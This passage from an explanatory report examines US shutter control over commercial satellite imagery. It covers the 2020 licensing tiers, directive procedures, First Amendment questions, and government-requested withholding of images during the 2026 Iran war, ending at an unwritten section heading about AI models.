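Under the 2006 rules, companies protected national security by not selling certain pictures, but the 2020 rule leaves most of that protection to the government. Commerce described temporary conditions as time for agencies to adapt to a new kind of picture before foreign companies began to sell it. Once the conditions expired, the company could sell the pictures, and the agencies would have changed their own operations. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, told Breaking Defense in 2020 that much of the burden had moved from companies to the national security community.

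In slides first shown to its advisory committee in 2020, the licensing office described the aim more bluntly as "Shift risk burden to U.S. Government". One sign of success listed in the slides was having as many Tier 2 licences as possible. Tier 2 satellites sell something that only American companies offer, so customers buy it from the United States, and Washington can still stop the sales in an emergency. By this measure the rule began badly, as Tier 2 shrank from six licences in 2021 to one in mid-2023, while Tier 1 grew from 61 to 74. Some satellites should then have moved from Tier 3 to Tier 2 when the first temporary conditions expired.

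Security officials never accepted that they could adapt to everything. In October 2021 Stacey Dixon, the deputy director of national intelligence, told an industry conference that the government was working to reduce the burden on companies, but that "lifting some restrictions will not be possible". Other officials told Breaking Defense that the government did not want the public to watch some places closely. Their objection is strongest for fixed sites such as shipyards and test ranges, because three years may not be enough to change how these work.

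Commerce argued in the rule that if the government could not protect itself within three years, foreign companies would probably be close to selling the same pictures by then, and a permanent limit would only encourage them. This argument is sound for data that foreign companies are about to offer, but weaker where the American lead is long, as it was in radar, because a limit there might have given years of protection. The Secretary can renew conditions in such cases, and the Pentagon used this power sparingly in 2023.

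Nobody has published an estimate of any harm the shift has done to the armed forces or intelligence agencies. In the 2019 draft, Commerce admitted that the security benefit of its licensing was difficult to quantify. In an October 2024 briefing, four years after the rule took effect, the licensing office was still asking what the effect on the national security community had been, and "what trades have we actually made".

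## What is shutter control, and when may the government use it?

Shutter control is the government's power to order a licensed company to temporarily stop collecting or distributing images. Since 2020 the regulations have called such an order a limited-operations directive. Shutter control is meant for a crisis and the places it affects, whereas resolution caps applied at all times. The power has been part of American licensing since 1994, but no formal order was publicly known as of July 2026.

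### From PDD-23 to the 2020 rule

Under Condition 7 of PDD-23, as given in the White House fact sheet, the Secretary of Defense defined when national security might be in danger, and the Secretary of State did the same for foreign policy and international obligations. After consulting them, the Secretary of Commerce decided whether to limit a company's images. The limits could go as far as the situation required, and a secretary who disagreed could appeal to the President.

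NOAA turned this condition into regulations that took effect on 30 August 2000. They required officials to impose limits only "for the smallest area and for the shortest period necessary", and to consider milder measures such as a delay. Via Satellite's *Remote Sensing Regulations Raise Concerns Among Industry Players* reported that companies were still unhappy. John Copple, who ran Space Imaging, thought the rules might go beyond what the policy's drafters had intended. Industry sources complained that political appointees had no written standard for deciding that a threat existed. The government could halt a company's business for any length of time, which made it hard to forecast revenue or keep promises to customers.

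John Baker, a RAND policy analyst, viewed the rules more favorably. He thought they at least assured companies that the government would follow a procedure. He also expected officials to be extremely reluctant to spell out in advance when they would use the power, and said nobody would know how the rules worked until the government used them in a major security crisis.

The 2006 regulations kept the government's power to impose shutter control. They also required companies to write, update and follow long plans for protecting their data, from the satellite's radio links to storage on the ground.

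In April 2017 the Commerce, State, Defense and Interior departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence signed a new agreement on licensing. Section IV(D), on shutter control, gives Commerce a much smaller role than PDD-23 did. Defense or State now determines which limits are necessary, and Commerce must impose them at once, though it can object.

The Commerce Department printed the agreement as appendix D of the 2020 rule. Some companies had feared that the agencies would change it without consulting the public, so the rule applies only the 2017 version, and any amendment needs a new rulemaking before it can affect a licence. The larger change in 2020 was to exempt most satellites from shutter control.

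### How a directive would work

Section IV(D) sets out these steps:

1. The Secretary of Defense finds that there is a period of increased concern for national security, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Alternatively, the Secretary of State finds that international obligations or foreign policy interests require a limit.
2. The departments try to agree on the terms with Commerce, first among staff and then, if necessary, between the secretaries in person. Defense or State may skip this step if the matter is too urgent.
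3. The Secretary of Defense or State issues a written determination that describes the interest at risk and the limits needed. Neither may delegate this, although an acting secretary may do it.
4. Commerce immediately notifies the companies, and the limits take effect. The President's national security and science advisers receive copies.
5. If the Secretary of Commerce thinks the limits are inappropriate, he objects at the same time as he imposes them. The national security adviser may then bring the Cabinet secretaries together and, if they still disagree, refer the matter to the President. Officials try to settle it within seven working days.

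A dispute in Washington therefore does not delay the order. The companies have no role in any of the five steps.

The agreement repeats the standard of the smallest area and shortest period. If the Pentagon wanted to hide ships and aircraft at ten bases in the Middle East, circles with a radius of 20 km around the bases would cover about 12,600 square kilometres, while an order for the whole of Iraq would cover 35 times as much. Officials must also consider "modified operations" that stop short of a ban, such as delaying the images, lowering their quality, narrowing the satellite's field of view, obscuring part of a picture or requiring encryption. A delay of a few days protects a moving convoy but does little for a command building, which lower-quality images would protect better.

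These limits on the government are weaker than they look. The agreement says that officials "should" keep the area small and the period short, and it creates no legal rights that a company could enforce. It requires the Secretary to describe the interest at risk but doesn't say how serious the risk must be. Unlike a temporary condition, a directive has no expiry date. The standards are still vague, as companies complained in 2000.

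A company would also find it hard to appeal a directive. Directives are not on the rule's list of decisions that companies may challenge before Commerce. New licence conditions are on the list, but even if a directive counted as one, the rule bars appeals insofar as they involve military or foreign affairs functions.

### What the company must do

Companies with Tier 2 or Tier 3 satellites have duties even when no directive is in force, because they must be able to obey one at any moment.

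| | At all times | During a directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Normal collection and sales | Only what the directive allows |
| Encryption | The ability to encrypt, with a key of at least 256 bits | Encryption of the satellite's control links and of the data the directive specifies |
| Contacts | A contact and an alternate, kept up to date | The contacts receive the order |
| Government inspection | At least 48 hours' notice | Immediate access to any part of the system |

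In the explanation published with the 2020 rule, the Commerce Department said that inspectors may ask a company to show that it could switch on encryption if an order arrived. A company that failed would be breaking its licence, even though there was no order. Commerce also understood that some systems cannot switch encryption on and off, so companies with those systems have to encrypt all the time. A company that rents ground stations must make the stations' owners comply, and may not use the stations if it can't.

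The 2020 rule has no equivalent of the 1994 requirement for a data format the government could use in a crisis. It lets officials into the system only to check that the company is obeying the directive and its licence. If the government wants the images the public cannot have, it has to buy them.

The government still prepares for such orders. In its 2026 application guide, the Office of Space Commerce asks applicants for the name, job title, phone number and email address of a limited-operations contact, plus either a second person or a response team. But after the staff firings that Breaking Defense reported in February 2025, an urgent order would have had to go out through NOAA's lawyers or someone else at Commerce.

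If a company defied a directive, Commerce could investigate, issue subpoenas and impose fines, but it would need a federal court to suspend the licence. A judge would therefore probably see the case only after the company had refused to obey.

### Which companies must obey

The rule requires companies to obey directives only for Tier 2 and Tier 3 satellites (sections 960.9 and 960.10). Section 960.8, which lists the conditions for all satellites, requires every company to operate its satellite in a way that preserves national security. But it defines that duty by reference to the other conditions in the licence, and section 960.11 forbids Commerce from adding conditions later on its own initiative. The owner of a Tier 1 satellite may therefore keep selling images of a war zone while a directive is in force, though it must still obey other laws, such as sanctions.

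Commerce exempted Tier 1 because a foreign satellite could keep taking the same images whatever the American company did. John Goehring, a Defense Department lawyer writing in his own name, agreed, arguing in *U.S. Commercial Space Regulation* (2023) that further limits on Tier 1 satellites would be counterproductive.

The argument holds only as long as the foreign company keeps selling. A satellite's tier depends on what buyers can usually get, but a crisis may change what is available. Canada and Germany can restrict sales by their own companies, and other allies might agree to do the same during a war. The American companies in Tier 1 could then become the main source of detailed images of the war zone. The US government could not order them to stop, and Commerce could not move their satellites back to Tier 2 on its own initiative.

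Conversely, if a foreign company started selling equivalent images during a directive, Commerce could move the American satellite to Tier 1. The owner's duty to obey the directive would end when Commerce announced the change by letter.

The shutter control duty still applies after a Tier 3 satellite's temporary conditions expire, because the satellite normally moves to Tier 2, which carries the same duty. The Office of Space Commerce's slides on the 2020 rule listed "hyper-tailored shutter control for emergencies" as one of the rule's aims.

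The share of licences subject to shutter control fell from about a third in September 2021 to about a quarter by mid-2023, according to NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023).

NOAA does not publish the tier of each American satellite system, so nobody outside the government and the companies can say for certain which of the main fleets had to obey directives in 2026. A licence covers a system rather than a company, so one company can have systems in different tiers. The public evidence allows some guesses:

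- **Vantor**, the new name of Maxar, flies WorldView-3. France's Pléiades Neo matches its resolution, and so do some of China's Jilin-1 satellites on NOAA's list. On resolution alone WorldView-3 therefore belongs in Tier 1, although NOAA may have given weight to other factors.
- **Planet** has more than two hundred satellites, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) calls the frequency of its pictures unparalleled among commercial satellites. If NOAA gave enough weight to frequency, Planet's daily images would be in Tier 2 or Tier 3.
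- **Radar companies** had satellites in Tier 3 until 2023, to judge by the Breaking Defense report that the end of temporary conditions that year was particularly important for them. Those satellites would now be in Tier 2, or in Tier 1 if a foreign radar matched them.

Some American satellites need no imaging licence, so shutter control does not apply to them. HawkEye 360, a company in Virginia, flies satellites that locate radio signals on the ground, including those from radars and jammers. According to Goehring, NOAA decided in 2016 that the company did not need a remote-sensing licence because radio signals cannot be turned into pictures of the Earth's surface. HawkEye 360's satellites detected GPS jamming in and around Ukraine before the Russian invasion of February 2022. An army trying to hide its movements would have good reason to worry about such data too.

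### Is an order to withhold images a prior restraint?

In 1987, before any private American imaging satellite had flown, the Office of Technology Assessment published a study of satellite newsgathering. It concluded that as newsrooms used more images, the media's First Amendment rights to free speech and a free press were certain to clash with national security.

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. According to Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, the Supreme Court objects to prior restraint because the government suppresses speech before anyone has properly determined that the Constitution does not protect that speech. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would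 harm national security.

Barbara Cochran, president of the Radio-Television News Directors Association, applied this reasoning to satellite images in 2000. She told Via Satellite that the government could not block publication on foreign policy grounds unless it presented evidence in court and a judge ruled. NOAA's rules set a much lower threshold and left the decision to the executive branch, which she called "fundamentally unconstitutional". Her objection applies equally to the current procedure, which lets a Cabinet secretary issue an order on foreign policy grounds without a judge's approval.

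The government's defenders can reply that a satellite company accepts, as a condition of its licence, that it may be directed to hold back its images. A newspaper may still print a picture it already has, or a similar one it buys from a French company. Columbia Journalism Review concludes that the power is largely insulated from a First Amendment challenge because it is directed at a corporation, not a news publisher.

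That distinction is not always clear, because satellite companies also publish. In March 2026 Vantor released images of damaged Iranian sites to the press and wrote about rebuilding work there on its blog. An order to stop would have kept the company from publishing, as well as cutting off a supplier to newsrooms. A broadcaster with its own satellite would also be both licensee and publisher, though the Office of Technology Assessment thought owning one would be too expensive.

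The government might also argue that images for sale are commercial speech, which gets less protection. Justia reports that most federal appeals courts do not apply the prior restraint doctrine to commercial speech. But commercial speech mainly means advertising, and newspapers keep their protection even though people pay for them. A picture of a bombed building seems much closer to news than to advertising.

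The government's case would probably be strongest for an order delaying battlefield images by a few days, and much weaker for one that kept archived images from the public for months because they embarrassed an ally. No court has ruled on the question, because there has been no formal order for a company or newsroom to challenge.

### Why has the government never issued a formal order?

Defense One reported in November 2023 that the government had never used shutter control. Columbia Journalism Review reported the same on 11 May 2026, while Planet was withholding images of the Middle East during the Iran war.

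Some trade reports from that war suggest otherwise. In May, SatNews (2026) described Planet's limits as a "directive". When Planet lifted them that summer, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) referred to "administrative directives" and to shutter control at the government's request. But Planet told its customers in an email, quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, that the government had asked companies to withhold images "voluntarily". A limited-operations directive is compulsory, so the trade reports were using the terms loosely. A secret directive is possible, because the rule does not require the government to publish one. It would be hard to hide for long, since customers would notice the missing images and the company would want to explain that it had no choice.

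Commerce, NOAA and the Pentagon's imagery agency declined to comment to Columbia Journalism Review on the 2026 limits. The most likely reasons the government avoided a formal order come from the rule itself and from people in the industry.

Since 2020 an order would have reached too few companies, whereas a request can go to every company, whatever its tier.

Foreign companies would also have filled the gap. Two years before the tiers existed, the Aerospace Corporation (2018) warned that the US government was losing its remaining leverage, including shutter control, because of foreign competition.

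Mark Brender of Space Imaging had made a similar point to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He said that Israel, France, Japan and India had launched high-resolution satellites by then, and he saw little reason to impose shutter control when 600 journalists were travelling with the troops.

Foreign competition cannot be the whole explanation, because it was weak in the early years. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in fine detail. A formal order would have worked well, but the Pentagon bought the images instead. The purchase gave the government the pictures and kept them from others. It also paid Space Imaging, Ikonos's operator, which would have lost sales without compensation under an order, at a time when Washington wanted a healthy American industry.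 The 2020 rule does not provide payment for lost sales either.

A formal order can harm a company even after it is lifted. Foreign customers had long worried that Washington would cut them off in a crisis, and an order would confirm that fear. Experts told Columbia Journalism Review that even the voluntary limits of 2026 could push buyers towards suppliers outside the United States.

A formal order is also riskier for the officials who issue it. A Cabinet secretary has to approve it personally and describe the interest at risk, and critics can then question whether the restricted area was the smallest possible. News organisations could challenge the order in court, and the government might lose the power altogether if a judge agreed with Cochran. A request is much harder to challenge and doesn't have to meet any of the standards in section IV(D). The 2026 request asked companies to withhold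 images indefinitely.

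## How has Washington kept images back without a formal order?

In four wars since 2001, buyers have lost access to images that American companies could have supplied, although no limited-operations directive is publicly known. In Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought the images. Planet and Maxar held back images of Gaza, and it is unclear whether Washington asked them to. The US government cut off Ukraine's access to images that the US was paying for, and in the 2026 war with Iran it asked American companies to stop releasing images.

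| War | Means | When | Area | Did the government pay? | Who could still get images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afghanistan | The Pentagon bought all the available time on Ikonos | From October 2001 | Afghanistan | Yes | The Pentagon; others could buy only coarser foreign images |
| Gaza | Planet and Maxar delayed or limited releases | From October 2023 | Gaza and the surrounding region | No payment reported | Buyers of foreign images; the public, for images the companies chose to release |
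| Ukraine | Washington suspended Ukraine's access to images it had bought | March 2025, temporarily | Everything on the government's platform | It had already bought the images | The platform's other users and the companies' own customers |
| Iran | Planet set its own delays, then complied with a government request | From 6 March 2026; partly lifted by November | Iran, the Gulf states, allied bases and existing conflict zones | No payment reported | Customers Planet approved case by case; buyers of foreign images |

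### Afghanistan: buying the images

When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available imaging time on the commercial satellite Ikonos, so nobody else could order a picture from it, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

A satellite like Ikonos passes over a country for only a few minutes at a time and can take a limited number of pictures on each pass. A customer who books them all leaves none for anyone else. The Pentagon could keep images from others this way without having to show that they endangered anyone.

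Buying up all the images works only when there is a single seller. DigitalGlobe launched QuickBird that same month, and by 2026 Planet alone was flying more than two hundred satellites. French, South Korean and Chinese companies were selling detailed images too. To buy up every image of the Gulf, the Pentagon would have needed contracts with all of them, and the Chinese companies had little reason to agree.

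### Gaza: delays by the companies

After the Gaza war began in October 2023, Planet and Maxar both started to limit or delay images of the region. This was voluntary withholding, meaning that the companies acted without a formal order. Some images still came out. Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian harm, used Planet's images to study an attack on the Lebanese border that killed the Reuters journalist Issam Abdallah, and the images helped identify the Israeli vehicles that had probably fired.

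Researchers could also use the free images from Europe's Copernicus programme, whose Sentinel-2 satellites have a GSD of 10 m at best. A tool built in 2023 to track destruction in Gaza combined these with sharper American images, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), a summary of a New York Times report. The coarse images can show that a block has changed, but researchers need the sharper ones to tell what kind of building stood there and what kind of weapon hit it.

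There is little evidence of a government role in 2023. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told Columbia Journalism Review that the limits of 2026 were "business as usual" and that "the only difference now is that the public knows about it". If he is right, officials had made similar requests before. But the companies may have acted on their own, since they had reasons to be careful with images of active fighting.

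### Ukraine: cutting off a user

The US government buys commercial satellite images in bulk and shares them with allies through an online platform. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to the platform after President Trump paused intelligence sharing and aid. The government had only stopped sharing images it had bought, so satellite companies could keep selling theirs and did not have to change what they released to the public.

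A year earlier, in May 2024, Ukraine had itself announced a memorandum of understanding with satellite companies, which it did not name, to restrict images of its territory because Russia could exploit them. Washington is therefore not the only government that can get companies to withhold images voluntarily, and a country at war may want this for the same reason the Pentagon does.

### Iran: from four days to indefinitely

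The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel and American bases in the Gulf. On 2 March, CNN published a satellite image of a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had just killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike. The next day, The New York Times published a first survey of damage to American sites in the Gulf. Much of the satellite reporting in those days relied on Planet, whose customers normally receive images within hours.

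On 6 March Planet announced that it would hold back new images of the Gulf states for 96 hours. The hold did not cover Iran, and Planet did not say whether American officials had asked for it, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar.

A few days later Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and expanded the area to all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Reports date this announcement from 9 to 11 March. In Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*, a spokesperson said the company had consulted "experts inside and outside of government" but that no government body had requested the change.

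On 4 April, Planet told customers by email that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" in a designated area. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, that Planet expected the policy to last until the conflict ended. Until then, the company would release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Planet called this arrangement a "managed access model", according to AFP's *US satellite imagery firm announces blackout on Middle East war pics* (2026).

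The new policy applied to every image taken since 9 March. Planet was therefore withholding images taken between 9 and 21 March, which customers should already have been able to get under the 14-day delay the company had thought sufficient a month earlier.

The area was also very large. Iran alone covers more than 1.6 million square kilometres, whereas circles with a radius of 20 km around 15 bases would cover less than 19,000. Columbia Journalism Review called the scope and duration of the restrictions unprecedented.

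### Vantor and the other companies

Vantor, Planet's main American competitor, said the government had not contacted it. It told Reuters that it had for years reserved the right to tighten access during conflicts and was now doing so in parts of the Middle East. It could limit who ordered new images or bought old ones of places where American and allied forces were "actively operating" or that adversaries were "actively" targeting. Its one-off releases of Gulf images to the press stopped in March.

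Planet's email and Vantor's denial are hard to reconcile. Despite what Planet's email said, the government may not have contacted every company, perhaps skipping Vantor because Vantor's own controls already did what officials wanted. Vantor may also have been using a narrow definition of contact, since a spokesperson told Columbia Journalism Review that the company had received no "explicit" requests.

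Satellogic, another imaging company, put Iran on its list of places that require extra checks on buyers, and it limited general sales there, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026). BlackSky and Capella Space did not answer Columbia Journalism Review's questions.

### What has stayed restricted since July

On 5 July SatNews reported that Planet had lifted its restrictions after nearly four months. The satellites had kept photographing the region throughout, but software had hidden the images from customers. With the restrictions lifted, researchers could study months of past events. According to SatNews, the first images they examined showed damage to drone factories and new fortification of underground sites around Isfahan and Bushehr.

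SatNews did not name a source, and other evidence shows the restoration was at most partial. The United States resumed its strikes on Iran on 7 July. Two days later, the Israeli news site MigNews (2026) summarised a New York Times investigation that found American companies were still restricting sharp images of Iran and the surrounding region. The investigation also found gaps over Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan, and over Edwards Air Force Base in California.

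In October the American reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that over the previous six months they might have encountered "no-go security zones", areas for which it could not deliver detailed images or elevation models. Most were in the Middle East, with some in Europe and North America. The company said the zones had shrunk significantly in recent weeks as tensions eased.

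Planet had restored only part of the access to its imagery by November, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a New York Times opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. They reported that the year's restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Planet had released at least one recent image of the region by then, since Abdel-Ghani's article of 12 November carries a Planet image, distributed by Reuters, of a Saudi airport on 18 September.

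### Does withholding protect troops?

Planet said it wanted to help ensure that its images "do not contribute in any way to attacks" on allied personnel and civilians, in a statement carried in Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). A fresh image can help an attacker by showing where aircraft and air-defence launchers are parked or, just after a strike, whether the target needs hitting again. Townsend had warned of this danger after Iran's attack on al-Assad air base in 2020. Iran would not have to be a customer, because a buyer could pass the images on, and Planet said it was worried about "uncontrolled distribution".

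Sam Lair, a research associate at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, agreed that adversaries should not be able to use commercial images for targeting and welcomed Planet's openness. But he told Columbia Journalism Review that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and doubted that an indefinite hold solved it.

Lair's argument is strong for things that move, since most aircraft and launchers will be somewhere else after two weeks. Buildings stay put, but Planet withheld only images taken since 9 March, so anyone could still find them in older images. The longer hold does conceal slow change, such as a damaged radar that engineers have not repaired after a month. Knowing this could help an enemy plan its next raid, so a two-week delay removes most of the risk but not all of it.

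The size of the area is harder to justify. Iran does not need an American company's images to see its own cities. New images of Iran could help its gunners only where American forces were on Iranian soil or close to its coast. Lair guessed that the hold was "probably driven by embarrassing things" that public images had revealed. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager and co-founder of the nonprofit satellite venture Common Space, also thought the aim was to restrict the public's view of events.

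Planet probably imposed its first hold to protect American troops. The hold covered the Gulf states, where the troops were, and left out Iran, where a missile had hit a school and killed about 175 people. If embarrassment over the school had been the main motive, Planet would have started with Iran. But protecting troops does not explain everything that followed. Planet added Iran within days, and the government's request a month later covered a conflict zone that already included places far from the American bases under attack.

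### Where else could Iran get images?

Columbia Journalism Review reported in May that there was no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Several news organisations had reported that Russia gave Iran targeting data and that China supplied images. The Financial Times found that Iran acquired a satellite in 2024 that a Chinese company had built and launched.

MizarVision, another Chinese company, uses AI to process and label satellite images, and during the war it published pictures of American forces and bases in the Middle East. According to *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026), US intelligence believes Iranian forces used these pictures to choose targets. The labels matter because they save users much of the work of finding aircraft and radars in the raw images, which an image analyst would otherwise have to do.

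On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms, including MizarVision, for providing satellite images to Iran. Sanctions can make it harder for a foreign firm to do business, but they do not give Washington control over the firm's satellites or website. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. He doubted that the restrictions worked, because an adversary could still get images after journalists and aid groups had lost access.

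The best evidence that Iran could see the bases is the satellite images it released of more than a hundred strikes on sites used by the United States and its partners. Many of the strikes were not in any public tally. Washington Post reporters checked the images against the latest sharp images they could get from Planet and coarser ones from Copernicus. The comparison suggested that Iran's images were genuine. A separate search of older Planet images turned up ten more damaged or destroyed structures.

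The Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. By subtraction, it found about 207 of the structures in Iran's own images. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, concluded that the Iranians had "quite good targeting of their own".

This weakens the case for the restrictions but does not settle the question. The images of damage that Iran published after the strikes do not show how recent its images were when it chose the targets. Iran may also have had good images of some bases and poor ones of others, in which case American images could still have helped it. The most useful test would compare the accuracy of Iran's strikes before and after 6 March, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

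### Asking Europe for a delay

American officials also tried to limit images from Copernicus, a foreign source that anyone could use for free. According to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026), they asked Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, on 26 May to delay its images of the Gulf. The EU agreed on 13 July to hold them for 24 hours. This was a small example of the restraint abroad that PDD-23 had sought in 1994.

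Two weeks after publishing the decision, the EU withdrew it and declared it void. The delay continued anyway. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, compared when the Sentinel satellites took their images with when the images appeared online. He found four areas under a 24-hour delay:

- the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, where outside researchers had first noticed delays in the spring of 2025, during American strikes on Yemen;
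- the eastern Mediterranean, including Gaza and parts of Israel and the West Bank, since 28 March 2026;
- the Gulf of Oman, since 15 July 2026.

The EU had announced only the last of these. A spokesperson told Williams that the Mediterranean delay was meant to reduce threats from the wider war and had nothing to do with events in Gaza. The affected area does extend over the sea, but the delay also slowed reporting on land. When Israeli forces demolished homes in Hebron in October, researchers had to wait an extra day for images of the western half of the city.

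A week after Williams published, the European Commission acknowledged "restrictive measures" in AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). The Commission would not confirm which places they covered, and said such procedures stay secret unless the Council of member governments decides otherwise.

Europe's delay is far milder than Planet's. Everyone gets the same image after 24 hours, and Copernicus images are too coarse to show an individual aircraft clearly. Europe's approach is close to the remedy Lair proposed, but with a shorter wait and lower-resolution images.

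### What journalists lost

The missile on 28 February hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and most of the dead were children. Investigators at several news organisations used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify the weapon as a Tomahawk, which pointed to the United States. President Trump denied American involvement. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

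Planet's first hold came after those early images and did not cover Iran, so the Minab reporting shows what investigators could do before the restrictions. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told Columbia Journalism Review that without the early images the strike might have become "a contested claim rather than a documented event". He thinks the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most, because governments' accounts are still in dispute then. By that measure, even Planet's 96-hour delay, the mildest of the three, was too long.

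Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, was more measured, telling GIJN that a delay mainly reduces how certain investigators can be at an early stage, and that older images still help them work out where someone filmed a video. A two-week delay alone would have made the Minab findings slower and more tentative, while an indefinite one could have prevented journalists from checking some of them at all.

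Other sources of information were scarce. Internet traffic in Iran had fallen to 1 percent of its normal level, Payload reported, and Gulf governments were detaining people who shared images of drone attacks. Several reporters described stories they would have done with Planet's images, including some on damage to American equipment.

Newsrooms found substitutes for part of what they had lost:

- **Airbus** sold sharp French images for a few hundred dollars each, and resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany offered others. Airbus would not discuss its policy on the region.
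- **Copernicus** helped the New York Times to show the destruction of towns in southern Lebanon, and Reuters to identify a suspected oil spill near Iran's Kharg Island.
- **Radar images** from Sentinel-1 let Bellingcat map damage across Iran and the Gulf.
- **Weather satellites** helped a team writing for New Lines Magazine to model the smoke from burning oil depots in Tehran.

Finding a known place in these images is easier than discovering something unexpected. Logan Williams of Bellingcat, who later uncovered the Copernicus delays, said that Planet's frequent coverage had helped his team find new stories and follow moving ships. A reporter who buys one Airbus image must already know where to look. Iran chose which strikes to show in its releases, and the Post could check those releases only because it still had Planet's older images.

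### What it did to buyers' trust

The clearest commercial effect so far is that European companies gained business. In May SpaceNews reported that newsrooms, energy traders, insurers and shipping firms were turning to them. Iran had blocked the Strait of Hormuz, and traders wanted to know which ships were getting through. The area-wide hold cut these customers off even though they had nothing to do with targeting troops.

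Governments had started to worry earlier, and after Washington cut off Ukraine in 2025, companies including Vantor saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellite systems. Distrust of Washington can therefore bring sales to an American company that is willing to sell the whole system instead of the images. In 2026 a German ministry awarded Planet's German subsidiary a similar contract. Germany gets exclusive use of dedicated satellite capacity, with the data hosted in Europe, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026). The announcement does not mention the Iran restrictions, so it is only weak evidence of their effect, but it shows that a foreign government was still willing to buy from Planet on terms that gave it more control.

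News organisations cannot afford that kind of contract. Greer's Common Space wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid groups and is looking for a country outside US control to base it in. It still has to raise the money. According to MigNews, independent consortia plan to launch satellites in 2028.

Landsat, the free government program that began American civilian satellite imaging, may become less independent. The Trump administration has cut funding for NASA's next Landsat mission and told the agency to study whether companies could take over the work. Researchers warn that relying on companies would expose Landsat to the same pressures Planet faces.

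### Why the companies comply

The government that makes the requests is also the companies' largest customer, and newsrooms are a small market by comparison. According to MigNews, the New York Times investigation found that some operators get as much as 59 percent of their revenue from US defence and intelligence agencies. DigitalGlobe already relied heavily on one such contract in 2013. Defence and intelligence was the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and expanded by more than 50 percent in 2025.

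American intelligence officials have confirmed that they give companies guidance about sensitive areas, MigNews reports. Ballinger thinks such requests carry great weight because of the companies' government contracts. Officials don't need to mention the contracts when they ask, and the companies also know that the government licenses them and could issue a formal order.

None of this proves that Planet gave in to pressure. It had already imposed a 14-day delay that it described as its own decision, and its managers may have been afraid of helping to kill American soldiers. A company that sold an image used in a deadly strike would also face public anger, whether or not the Pentagon was its customer. But fear of losing revenue from the contracts would also lead Planet to withhold images, so it is hard to tell these motives apart.

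If Vantor's account is accurate, the government got much of what it wanted without saying anything to the company.

### What a request leaves out

In its email, Planet attributed the April request to "the U.S. government" without naming an agency or official. The Pentagon told Reuters that it does not comment on intelligence matters. The public knows the reasons only from Planet, and no official has publicly explained why the area had to include all of Iran or why 14 days was not enough.

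Unlike a formal directive, the request did not require a Cabinet secretary's signature, written grounds or a chance for Commerce to object. Nobody outside the government can tell whether Commerce, which is supposed to represent the industry, had any say.

Washington also left the end date to the companies. Planet expected to withhold images until the conflict ended, but it did not say who would decide when it had ended. If SatNews was right about the July restoration, Planet began to reopen its archive two days before the strikes resumed.

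Planet decided which images were urgent or in the public interest, and customers could appeal only to Planet. A newspaper that wanted an image of a damaged American base had to persuade a company that earns much of its money from the American military. One advantage over a blanket ban was that Planet could make exceptions quickly. Companies were also legally free to refuse the government's request, though none is known to have done so.

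Villanueva, a national security lawyer, argues for separating evidence of past events from operational intelligence, which helps an army decide what to do next. For example, a month-old image of a destroyed school is evidence, while an hour-old image that labels an air-defence battery is intelligence. This distinction could have narrowed the request. He proposes judging an image service by how timely it is, how closely it is tailored to the fighting and who uses it. By those standards, MizarVision's labelled images of American bases deserve far more suspicion than Planet's archive.

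His argument also suggests that a company's claim to be civilian under the laws of war weakens as its service becomes more selective and it works more closely with one side's forces. If Planet withholds images from the public while still supplying the US military, an adversary has a better argument for treating its satellites and ground stations as military targets.

In November the New York Times reported that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. Such a plan could set written grounds and limits for future requests, which the 2026 request lacked. It could also make compliance a condition of payment for every contractor, including owners of Tier 1 satellites, which a formal directive cannot restrict.

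## What limits have been placed on the AI models the public may use?

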